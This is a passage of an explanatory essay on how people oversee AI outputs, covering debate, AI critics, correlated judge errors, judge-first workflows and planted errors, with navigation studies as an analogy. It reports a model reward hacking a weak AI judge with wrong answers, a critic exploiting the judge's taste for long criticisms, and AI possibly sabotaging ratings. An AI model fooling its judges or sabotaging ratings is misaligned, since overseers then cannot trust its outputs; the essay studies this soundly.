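| Factual article | Look up each claim | Important facts may be missing, and the checking may take longer than the writing |
| Forecast | Wait for the outcome | The decision usually can't wait, and one outcome says little about whether "70% likely" was right |
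| Judgement of intent | Look for other evidence of what the person knew or wanted | There may never be a clear answer |

The insurance claim contains several of these tasks. Anyone can add up the receipts, but whether the claimant knew about the leak before buying the policy is a judgement of intent, and splitting it into steps doesn't make it checkable. Every step can also be right and the recommendation still wrong. If clause 9 excludes slow leaks and the AI doesn't mention it, the new clerk will confirm three true statements and pay a claim that the insurer should have refused.

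Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it, for instance by writing tests before the code. This is a good answer to many of the hard cases, but somebody still has to know the subject. In the migration example, nobody had written a test for the courier export. A test is independent knowledge that someone wrote down earlier. It runs every time, even when the engineer is tired or has left the company, but someone must keep it up to date.

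In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth doubts that checking is easy in general. On Wentworth's reading, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks it usually is, and therefore expects people to be able to delegate a lot of work to AI. Wentworth argues that most things people buy, such as fridges, have faults that would have been worth paying to avoid but that buyers don't know to look for. Someone who orders software could in principle have a computer prove that it does what they want, but stating precisely what they want may take as much work as writing the software.

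Language models seem to be better at checking than at solving, at least in mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models judged the steps of their own solutions to very hard problems, and made fewer errors in judging the steps than in writing them. The evidence on factual questions is more mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier study that found no advantage for checking, but disputes its conclusion.

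A fault that is hard to find may be easy to recognise once someone points it out. An engineer could miss the courier export for weeks and still confirm the problem in a minute if a colleague showed them the file. If AI systems can point out faults in this way, overseers may need to know much less.

### AI critics and debate

An *AI critic* is a model that looks for mistakes in another model's answer. In *debate*, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Debate is meant to help the judge recognise a flaw they could not have found alone, once the other side points it out.

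Another reason supporters of directives want AI checkers is that AI now knows more than most reviewers in many fields. If an AI errs once in 200 outputs, an overseer might catch 60% of those errors and still make things worse on balance. By the error-rate formula in the first section, this happens when the overseer wrongly rejects more than about 0.3% of the AI's right answers, unless missed errors do much more harm than false overrides. Few people are that accurate outside their own specialty.

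An experiment on debate supports this view of human reviewers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when people instead questioned a single AI that argued for one answer. It reached 65.3% in the best arrangement, where several people voted with different weights.

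Debate therefore helped, but people in the basic arrangement were still only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. In one setting, GPT-5.2 was right about 85% of the time before reading the debate and 90% afterwards. If these people had been able to overrule it, they would probably have introduced many more errors than they corrected. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller gap on claims about COVID-19. After a debate, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people.

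But these experiments may understate what a real overseer can contribute. Carro and colleagues chose topics that few people know about and made sure that roughly half their judges started with a mistaken general belief. An overseer at work may know less than the AI about databases or medicine but more about the case, such as what a customer said on the phone yesterday, which the AI can't work out from general knowledge.

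AI judges don't always benefit from debate either. In the study by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps. They gave a weaker AI judge a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems, with either the stronger model's defence alone or both the defence and a critic's view.

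The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. In those three pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected right answers about as often as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a long debate may be unnecessary.

Two things distinguished the successful pairs. The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other pairs, judges did much less checking once a critic was present. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a critic that reports "no problems found" is itself giving a directive, and human overseers could easily fall into the same habit of checking less.

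A check also has to keep working during training, as *Proof-Carrying Cognition* requires. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. The model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge would accept (*reward hacking*). When a critic argued against each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. More importantly, with the critic, accuracy no longer fell as training continued.

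This worked only because the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, the critic learned that the judge favoured long criticisms, and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless designers restrict it. However, their 150-word limit also cut short some criticisms that might have been useful.

### Blind spots that AI systems share

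Checking by AI works best if the checker's mistakes differ from those of the AI that it checks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far this is true for nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is *φ*, then *k* judges are worth about

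*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent ones. With *k* = 9 and the measured *φ* of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. More judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the number can never exceed 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

Human annotators did better on the same measure, with values of 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because "wrong" meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people and some of the sentences are ambiguous. But Kohli also found a value of about two on a different task.

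Researchers disagree about whether using a checker from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

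Even a different type of system may repeat the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the language models shared nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT model may give high marks to a flawed clinical text by another GPT model because neither can recognise the error.

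Debate does not catch a mistake that both sides make. If both debaters and the judge think that only two programs use the phone column, no one will mention that the courier export uses it too. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more convincingly for positions that match their existing beliefs. This helps the judge when those beliefs are right, but it also makes arguments for a shared error more convincing.

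Giving the checker different information may help more than choosing a different model. Even a critic from another company will probably approve the migration if it reads the same two repositories as the agent, but it might find the export if it could search all five. An overnight trial on a copy of the shop's systems could catch the error without any AI, if the copy includes the export.

### Errors in the request

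All of these checks compare an answer with a question, but the question itself may be wrong. Skift's *Why it's your fault* describes a man from San Diego who flew to the East Coast and rented a car with a satnav. After 20 minutes he sensed that he was going the wrong way, then realised he had entered his home address in California, so every turn could have been correct for the address he gave.

The TravTek satnav had an alarm that alerted drivers when they had left the planned route, and drivers without the system took significantly longer to notice such mistakes. The alarm would not have helped the man from San Diego, because he was following the planned route exactly. His own sense of where he ought to be going made him suspicious.

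Requests to an AI can go wrong in less obvious ways. A manager who asks an agent to "remove duplicate customer records" may not have considered that a father and son can share a name and an address. If the agent does exactly what the manager asked, an AI critic that compares the result with the request will find nothing wrong. Wentworth expects this to be a major obstacle to delegating work to AI, because people often don't understand what they want well enough to ask for it.

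AI can catch some of these errors by questioning the request. A satnav could ask the driver to confirm a destination thousands of miles away, and an agent could ask what counts as a duplicate. This works when the request looks odd, but an address on the wrong side of the right town wouldn't look odd. Showing the destination on a map before the car sets off would give the driver a chance to catch either mistake. The map is a small overview, and it helps only because the driver knows roughly where the destination should be.

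## The case for judging before seeing the AI's answer

Supporters of the third position care more about people making their own judgement before they see the AI's answer than about the form that answer takes. People who have already seen an answer can't easily tell what they would have thought without it. Suppose a driver has to say roughly where the destination lies before the satnav gives any guidance. If the driver says "east" and the route heads west, the driver will notice a conflict to sort out, whether the satnav speaks its directions or draws them on a map.

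Designers can have overseers form a judgement before the AI's answer influences them in two ways. In a *judge-first workflow*, overseers record a judgement, then see the AI's answer and may change their minds. In *independent aggregation*, overseers never see the AI's answer, and a fixed rule combines it with their judgement.

### How copying hides errors

An invented example shows why the order could matter. An AI and a clerk each decide whether a policy covers a claim, yes or no. The AI is right 90% of the time and the clerk 75%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 claims:

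| | Clerk right | Clerk wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 675 | 225 |
| AI wrong | 75 | 25 |

They disagree on 300 of the 1,000 claims. An insurer that investigated just these could find 75 of the AI's 100 errors. On the 700 claims where the two agree, the AI is wrong only 25 times.

Now suppose the clerk sees the AI's answer first and copies it half the time. The disagreements shrink to 150 and contain only 37.5% of the AI's errors. The rest are in claims where the clerk's agreement seems to confirm the AI's answer. But the clerk's accuracy rises from 75% to 82.5%, so a manager who tracked only accuracy would think the clerk had become a better reviewer.

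If people record an answer before seeing the AI's, a reviewer can tell whether they already agreed with the AI or changed their answer to match it. Workers in the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) chose before they saw the AI's recommendation, partly for this reason.

### Cognitive forcing

*Cognitive forcing* means adding a step that makes people think about a decision before they can accept a suggestion. Doctors used such steps before AI, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested them with AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its mistakes, and it missed the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

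Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others used one of the forcing designs, which made them either choose before seeing the suggestion and then revise, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
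| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%, but people with no AI did far better on the meals it got wrong. Forcing also barely changed overall accuracy, which suggests that people followed good suggestions slightly less often too.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. This weakens the case for judging first, because choosing first did not clearly work better than just having to wait. The benefit may have come from the pause rather than from committing to an answer, although the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest difference.

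Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a test with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people read a conversation and a document, then tried to write a correct reply. Those who wrote their own reply before seeing the AI's relied less on the AI, but this did not prevent the harm from its made-up claims.

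*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reported more encouraging results. When 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans for pieces of writing, a design called "Assumptions" reduced over-reliance the most without adding mental effort. Participants thought a different design was more helpful, so a company that relied on its users' preferences would probably have picked the one that reduced over-reliance less.

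Miller's more basic objection is that forcing still centers on the AI's recommendation. A clerk who has decided against a claim and then sees "covered", with reasons, gets nothing to help test "not covered" or a partial payment. Miller would want evidence for and against each option.

### Experts who judge first

Some doctors already recommend judging first. Doraiswamy and Benioff describe a Duke University test of an AI tool that looks for swelling and tiny bleeds in the brain scans of Alzheimer's patients. The tool helped expert radiologists find both, but it also raised false alarms. The Duke team advised reading the scan carefully first and using the tool as a second opinion.

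*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's flags immediately, and eight saw them only after recording their own decisions. Those who judged first agreed with 65% of the AI's flags, compared with 71% for the others. Nearly all of this gap came from findings that were not critical to the dog's health.

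The radiologists who judged first made little use of the AI. They disagreed with it on roughly 1,400 of their 10,560 decisions but changed only 70. Committing to an answer seems to protect people from bad advice partly by making them ignore advice in general.

Accuracy on the findings that radiologists seldom dispute fits this explanation. When the AI was wrong, radiologists who judged first were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw the AI's answer first. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96%. Judging first therefore raised the share of AI errors caught by four points, but it also raised the share of correct AI answers wrongly rejected (false overrides) by two. If these differences are real, which is uncertain with so few radiologists, judging first reduces total errors only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. At an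 AI error rate of 6%, it would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about eight times as bad as a false override.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found no advantage in judging before seeing a language model's answer. They randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see the AI's view of difficult cases either before or after giving their own. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's view first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to the patient, those who saw the AI's view first scored about nine points higher than those who judged first.

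But the AI in this trial was not independent of the clinicians. Those who judged first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering their answers, but it apparently copied them anyway. In a sample of these cases, the AI's own list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. A better design would save the AI's answer before showing the AI what the clinician wrote.

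Two studies suggest that experts can also abandon their own sound judgements. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions both unaided and with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had been right unaided resisted its advice 92% of the time if it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists' final estimates fell about midway between their own assessments and the AI's, and moved closer to the AI's under time pressure.

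Moving halfway toward the AI's answer can be reasonable, since the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. But once people have moved, their final answers are a poor check on the AI. An organisation that wants such a check should keep people's first answers and compare those with the AI's.

### Combining judgements that stay separate

Independent aggregation avoids the problem of people changing their minds too readily, or not readily enough, after seeing an AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple version, the *hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and an AI judge a case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, also without seeing the AI's answer.

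The researchers tested the idea on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, on subjects including skin cancer, deepfake videos and whether offenders would be rearrested. They simulated the procedure rather than having people work under it. They took judgements that people had made without AI, formed every possible pair of people for each case and calculated what the rule would have decided. They then compared the results with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice.

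The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points (about 4.5 on average). It needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI explained its advice, the tree still did better in 11 of 16 conditions. It did worse in three, all of which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task people got right only 51% of the time.

However, the tree was worse at catching the AI's errors. Tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who disagreed with wrong advice kept their own answer 80% of the time. The tree made up for this when the AI was right, which it was in 77% of cases overall. Tiebreakers then sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people who had disagreed with correct advice accepted it only 34% of the time.

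A rough calculation from these averages gives the two rates that matter for oversight:

| | Catch rate | False overrides |
|---|---|---|
| People who receive the AI's advice | 45% | 18% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 27% | 8% |

The tree makes fewer errors in total because the AI is usually right. But people with advice do better than the tree if a missed error is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a false override. In at least three of the ten datasets, the people answered before seeing the advice, so the comparison is partly between the two versions of the third position. Judging first seems better for catching errors, while independent aggregation seems better for average accuracy.

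The insurance example is more optimistic than these averages. The disagreements contained a little over half of the AI's errors, not three-quarters, presumably because people and AI find some of the same cases hard. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the method, found that the method is most likely to beat both people and AI when they are about equally accurate and their errors are not strongly correlated.

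### When people are much weaker than the AI

If each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and all errors are independent, then the tree's accuracy is

*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*

The terms cover the cases where the person and the AI are both right, where the AI is wrong but the person and the tiebreaker are right, and where the person is wrong but the AI and the tiebreaker are right. With *h* = 0.75 and *a* = 0.9, as in the insurance example, the result is exactly 90%. The insurer would pay for 1,300 human judgements per 1,000 claims and be no more accurate than the AI alone.

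This is because the tree overrules the AI only when both people oppose it. In the example, they do so on about 56 claims where the AI is wrong and about 56 where it is right, so the gains and losses cancel out. In general, the tree is more accurate than the AI alone only if

*a* < *h*² / (*h*² + (1 − *h*)²)

| Accuracy of each person | Cases that need a tiebreaker, with a 90% AI | Final accuracy, with a 90% AI | AI accuracy above which the tree does harm |
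|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42% | 79.2% | 69% |
| 75% | 30% | 90.0% | 90% |
| 85% | 22% | 95.2% | 97% |

As AI improves, the people have to improve too, or the tree makes the results worse. Better tiebreakers partly solve this problem. Berger and colleagues found that when the least accurate third of people had a tiebreaker from the most accurate third, the results were 17 points more accurate than when they worked alone with the AI's advice. Experts serving as tiebreakers would see only the disputed cases.

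The insurer could also have someone investigate the disagreements instead of asking for another opinion. A call to the plumber who repaired the pipe may settle a claim that a second clerk could only guess at. Even though the clerk is much weaker than the AI, their disagreements are useful because they show which claims to investigate.

### Google DeepMind's proposal and its critics

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a different rule for combining judgements. Their method, *hybridization*, uses the AI's rating when the AI is confident and people's ratings when it is not. They intend it for *amplified oversight*, which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems that may be more capable than they are. The combined ratings could then be used to train, evaluate and monitor other models.

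The rule needs an AI whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and people who do better than the AI on the cases that are hard for it. Both conditions held in the team's fact-checking experiment, where the rule raised accuracy from 87.7% with the AI alone to 89.3%. But the figures imply that the AI was confident in about half of its errors, so nobody would have checked them. If people had judged those items first, their disagreement with the AI could have exposed some of these errors. Under the rule, the migration in the earlier example would probably have gone through, because the agent had no reason to doubt its list of two programs.

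Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary even if AI becomes the better rater overall. AI may keep weaknesses that people don't share, and it might learn to sabotage the ratings. They also argue that people are, by definition, more accurate than AI about human preferences.

This last claim drew criticism when Bridgers, Jain and colleagues summarised the paper in an online post. A commenter called Charlie objected that people give different answers in different contexts, and sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection. Charlie also argued that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee would say about a proposal. If the prediction were accurate, the committee wouldn't need to meet, and Charlie added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one.

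Bridgers replied that people are the source of information about human values, even if it is hard to get from them. Bridgers suggested that careful deliberation could help, as could an AI that points out inconsistencies, and asked how anyone would know that the AI's predictions were accurate without some human input to evaluate them. Charlie agreed that people are the source but doubted that more deliberation would make them consistent. Charlie preferred to have AI learn an idea of human values that allows for inconsistency.

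Bridgers' question seems hard to avoid, because testing whether an AI can predict a committee's decisions requires comparing its predictions with the decisions of real committees that haven't seen the predictions. If the AI passes, far fewer committee meetings may be needed.

### Double work and users' dislike

Judging first adds little time when people have to study the case anyway. The veterinary radiologists spent just over three minutes per X-ray whether they judged before or after seeing the AI's answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, going first added about a minute to the roughly ten and a half minutes clinicians spent per case, and that difference could be due to chance.

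Judging first is a much greater burden when the AI's main purpose is to save people work. An engineer who wrote every migration before looking at the agent's version would have no use for the agent. A quicker option is to commit to only one part of the answer. Before opening the agent's overview, the engineer could spend two minutes listing the programs that use customers' phone numbers. An engineer who writes "checkout, support app, courier export" and then sees only two programs in the overview will notice at once that one is missing. This helps only if the engineer knows about the courier export and someone has chosen the right question in advance.

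Users often dislike having to judge first. Buçinca and colleagues found that people did worse with wrong advice when they liked and trusted the system more, and the radiologists who judged first rated the AI as less useful. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, however, about 95% of the clinicians in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work. The tool compared the clinician's view with the AI's and criticized both, so clinicians got something in return for their effort.

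### Planted errors

A manager who knows only that a reviewer approved 995 of 1,000 outputs can't tell whether the reviewer checked them carefully. Adding *planted errors*, outputs known to be wrong, to the reviewer's queue helps measure this. The share of planted errors that the reviewer rejects is an estimate of the catch rate, and the share of known-correct outputs that the reviewer rejects is an estimate of the false override rate. Airport security uses this method, with software that adds pictures of weapons to some X-ray images of bags to see whether screeners notice.

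*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study in which Dratsch and colleagues planted errors in suggestions that 27 radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The radiologists read 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
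|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. A hospital with a good AI would see mostly such cases, so it could easily conclude that its newest radiologists were as safe as its most experienced ones.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare. If an AI errs five times in 1,000 outputs, adding 20 planted errors makes mistakes about five times as common. Reviewers may then catch a larger share of errors than they would without the planted ones, so the measured catch rate may no longer be valid if the manager stops planting them.

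Measuring a reviewer's catch rate this way is slow, though. If the true rate is 60%, an estimate from 50 planted errors will usually be within about 14 percentage points of it, and one from 200 within about seven. At one planted error per working day, it takes ten weeks to reach 50. Reviewers who know about the scheme may also start to reject more answers, including correct ones, so the manager needs to track false overrides too. The software must also remove planted errors before anyone acts on them, so that approving a planted migration doesn't delete a real column.

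The hardest part is making the planted errors resemble the AI's real ones. Someone who has never heard of the courier export won't think of planting a migration that breaks it, and an AI that writes the errors may have the same blind spots as the AI under review. Real mistakes that were discovered later are a better source. If a migration once broke the courier export, the shop could put that migration back in the queue for engineers who weren't there when it happened.

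## What people learn about a place when they are told each turn

Judging first helps only people who already know something relevant, such as that the courier export exists. Supporters of overviews believe that people pick up such knowledge as they work and that directives prevent this. Supporters of directives mostly accept that people learn less when following them, but their case would be much easier to make if people learned just as much.

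Navigation researchers have tested the idea many times. In a typical experiment, people find their way through an unfamiliar area using one of several navigation aids. The researchers then take the aid away and test what the participants know about the area.

| Test | What people do | Knowledge it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scene recognition | Say which photographs show places they passed | Landmark |
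| Retracing | Walk the route again, or back, without help | Route |
| Sketching | Draw the trip from memory | Route and some survey |
| Pointing | Point to a place that is out of sight | Survey |
| Marking a map | Put places where they belong on a bare outline | Survey |

Someone who points at random will be off by 90 degrees on average. Overseers need something like survey knowledge to deal with new cases, so pointing and map-marking are the most relevant tests here. But many of the experiments tested people only with photographs or by having them retrace the route.

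### Early comparisons of GPS with paper maps

Researchers often cite Ishikawa's 2008 experiment with walkers as evidence that GPS stops people from learning. *Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* (Jarrett, 2008) reports that 66 people walked to six places in a city, on routes of 157 to 325 yards with three turns each. Twenty-two had a mobile phone with GPS and 23 had an A4 map. A researcher led the other 21 along each route before they walked it alone.

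The experiment is weaker evidence about maps than its reputation suggests. According to the abstract, quoted in Nova's *GPS versus maps versus direct experience* (2008), GPS users walked farther and stopped more often than both other groups. They also made larger direction errors and drew less accurate sketch maps than the people whom the researcher had led, who had already seen each route once and so could be expected to know it better. Jarrett, and later Topete, He and colleagues (2024) in *How is GPS used?*, say GPS users learned less than map users too. This may well be true, but the abstract doesn't report that comparison.

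*How does navigation system behavior influence human behavior?* (Brügger, Richter and Fabrikant, 2019) describes more direct evidence from Münzer and colleagues (2006). Pedestrians with paper maps learned more about the area than those with a navigation system but took longer to arrive. Navigation system users were worse at remembering where the intersections were and which way they had gone at each one.

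Münzer explains this with the *active learning hypothesis*, that people learn more about a place if finding their way takes some effort. The title of a 2012 paper by Münzer, Zimmer and Baus calls navigation assistance "a trade-off between wayfinding support and configural learning support" (*configural* learning means learning the layout). If this trade-off is unavoidable, an organisation has to choose between fast overseers and knowledgeable ones.

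### An arrow instead of a route

A direction cue might avoid the trade-off, because it leaves the choice of streets to the walker. Ishikawa and Takahashi, in *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools and Users' Wayfinding*, tested this with 24 students in Aoyama, a shopping district in Tokyo. Each student made three walks of roughly 800 to 1,100 metres, each with a different aid:

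- The route tool drew the shortest route on a phone map.
- The direction tool showed a similar phone map with an arrow towards the goal but no route.
- The paper map, on a sheet of A4, marked the start and the goal and nothing in between.

The phone's 3.5-inch screen showed only the area within 150 metres, so the start and the goal never appeared together. The researchers told the students they could take any route they liked, even with the route tool.

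To measure how far they did so, the researchers calculated how much each pair of students' routes overlapped:

overlap = shared length / √(length of one route × length of the other)

Two 800-metre routes that share 400 metres have an overlap of 0.5. Routes varied about half as much with the route tool as with the paper map, which suggests that most students followed the line. Routes varied as much with the arrow as with the paper map.

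The students then looked at about seven photographs of scenes visible from their route and 11 of other scenes, and said how sure they were of having seen each one. Their scores were about 20% lower with the route tool than with the paper map. Scores with the arrow were no better than with the route tool, even though the arrow had let the students choose their route back. They also looked at the direction tool for longer than at the paper map.

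The arrow had other drawbacks. Women made more turns with it than men did, possibly because they turned whenever the arrow moved. Takahashi and Ishikawa found in a separate experiment, reported in *Methods for Presenting Destinations in Pedestrian Tourist Navigation*, that people with a poor sense of direction tended to walk farther when they had only an arrow.

A sheet of A4 is much larger than a phone, so Ishikawa and Takahashi ran a second experiment to see whether size mattered. Another 24 students walked the same routes with a map of the whole area on the phone's screen. They remembered scenes less well than the students with the paper map, and about as poorly as those with the route tool or the arrow. They also spent longer looking at the map, and many complained that it was small and lacked detail. Much of the paper map's advantage seems to have come from its being on paper, although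 comparing two different groups of students gives weaker evidence than a comparison within the same group.

Photographs test only landmark knowledge. The students with the arrow may have learned something about the district's layout, but neither experiment tested this.

### A sound from the goal

In *Rethinking GPS navigation*, Clemenson, Maselli and colleagues (2021) tested people's knowledge of the layout, using a direction cue that didn't need a screen. The cue came from Soundscape, a Microsoft app for people with impaired sight. The app plays a clip-clop sound that seems to come from the direction of the goal, and adds a high "ting" when the phone points within 22.5 degrees of it. Some of the researchers worked for Microsoft.

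In a scavenger hunt across part of Microsoft's campus, fifty-three sighted people had to find five places in a fixed order, including a volleyball court and a hidden door. They had a photograph of each place on their phones. Some followed the sound. An experimenter read out turn-by-turn directions from a navigation app to the others, because such apps couldn't precisely locate the turns on the campus paths. Nobody could see their position on a map.

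Twenty-four of the participants were interns who had been on the campus for less than three weeks. The other 29 were employees who had been there for at least six months, some for more than 20 years. The researchers randomly assigned people within each group to the sound or the spoken turns.

| | Newcomers, spoken turns | Newcomers, sound | Employees, spoken turns | Employees, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
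| Pointing error before the hunt | 51° | 52° | 49° | 47° |
| Pointing error afterwards, from the same spot | 37° | 17° | 21° | 22° |
| Pointing error afterwards, from a new spot | 51° | 34° | 35° | 31° |
| Error in marking the places on a map | 178 m | 86 m | 108 m | 88 m |
| Distance walked | 2,327 m | 2,293 m | 2,261 m | 2,196 m |

From the starting point, newcomers who had followed the sound pointed with less than half the error of those who had heard each turn. They also placed the five locations on a map about twice as accurately, and they walked no farther. The direction cue seems to have avoided the trade-off here, at least if efficiency is measured by distance.

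The employees gained little or nothing from the sound. Clemenson and colleagues say the employees already had a reasonable mental map of the campus. But before the hunt, the employees had pointed to the five places hardly any better than the newcomers, so they still had something to learn. With spoken turns, their pointing improved by 28 degrees, compared with 14 for the newcomers. Perhaps, unlike the newcomers, they could relate each turn to what they already knew about the campus.

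If overseers are like the walkers in the study, directives harm beginners most. An experienced clerk who reads "reject the claim" may recognize the rule about slow leaks and remember the case as an example of it. A new clerk may learn only that the answer was "reject". This is speculation from a small study, but it would be fairly easy to test on clerks.

There are several reasons to be careful with the result:

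- The groups were small. Clemenson and colleagues calculated that they needed 80 people. With about a dozen newcomers per aid, a rough calculation puts the true difference from the starting point anywhere between 6 and 33 degrees. When the researchers compared how much each group had improved since before the hunt, the newcomers' advantage from the sound was not statistically significant.
- An experimenter who reads out directions is not the same as a navigation app. People might pay more attention to a companion than to a phone, and less to their surroundings.
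- The sound constantly indicated where the goal was, which is close to what the pointing test asks. Spoken turns contain no such information. Newcomers may therefore have learned more because they received more information about direction, and not because they chose their own way.

### Walking back without help

How much people learn about a route can vary even when an aid chooses every turn. Brügger and colleagues gave 64 people a tablet with a map showing an 800-metre route through a residential part of Zurich. The route had 14 intersections and six turns. Each person used one of four versions of the app, which differed in two ways.

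In two versions, the tablet buzzed at three landmarks and displayed a description of each. In the other two, the walkers picked three places themselves and typed a few words about them. The map showed the walker's position either all the time or for ten seconds when the walker pressed a button.

At the destination, the researchers told the walkers to imagine that they had lost their keys on the way and that the tablet's battery was dead. The walkers then had to retrace their exact route from memory, which they had not expected. The table shows how many went wrong at least once.

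| | Position always visible | Position visible at the press of a button |
|---|---|---|
| App pointed out landmarks | 6 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Walkers chose landmarks | 3 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

Half of the people whose app had pointed out landmarks made a mistake on the way back, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had chosen their own. The outward walk took a little over nine minutes on average, with no significant difference between the versions of the app, and nobody took a wrong turn.

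Having to press a button to ask for their position did not help people learn. Those who did worst had the button but no landmarks to choose, although Brügger and colleagues had expected the most automated version to be the worst. These people pressed the button a median of 14 times, compared with three for those who had to write descriptions. The researchers suspect that checking so often took people's attention away from the street. They also recorded eye movements, but only 26 recordings were good enough to analyse, and these showed no clear differences between the versions.

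Typing a few words about a place is itself a memory exercise, so the benefit may have come from taking notes rather than from having a choice. Either way, designers could easily try this with AI by asking a clerk to pick out three important facts in an insurance claim instead of having the AI highlight them. A ten-minute walk can't show whether clerks would still do this properly on their hundredth claim.

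Sugimoto, Kusumi and colleagues (2021), in *Online mobile map effect*, also had people retrace a route. Their 20 participants each walked two routes of about a kilometre in Kyoto, one with Google Maps on a 5.5-inch phone and one with an A4 paper map at four times the scale. Both maps showed the route to follow, but the phone gave no turn-by-turn instructions. They retraced the route less accurately after using the phone.

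Walkers did not choose their own route with either map, so something else must have made the difference. It could be the size of the map, or that the phone showed the walker's position. People with the paper map had to compare it with the street to work out where they were.

Before walking back, the participants rated how confident they were of finding the way. They were not significantly less confident after using the phone, and Sugimoto and colleagues conclude that the participants had not noticed how little they remembered. With only 20 people, the experiment could have missed a modest drop in confidence. If the conclusion is right, it is a problem for oversight, because overseers who don't realise that they know less have no reason to check more carefully.

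### Drivers with road maps and drivers with satnavs

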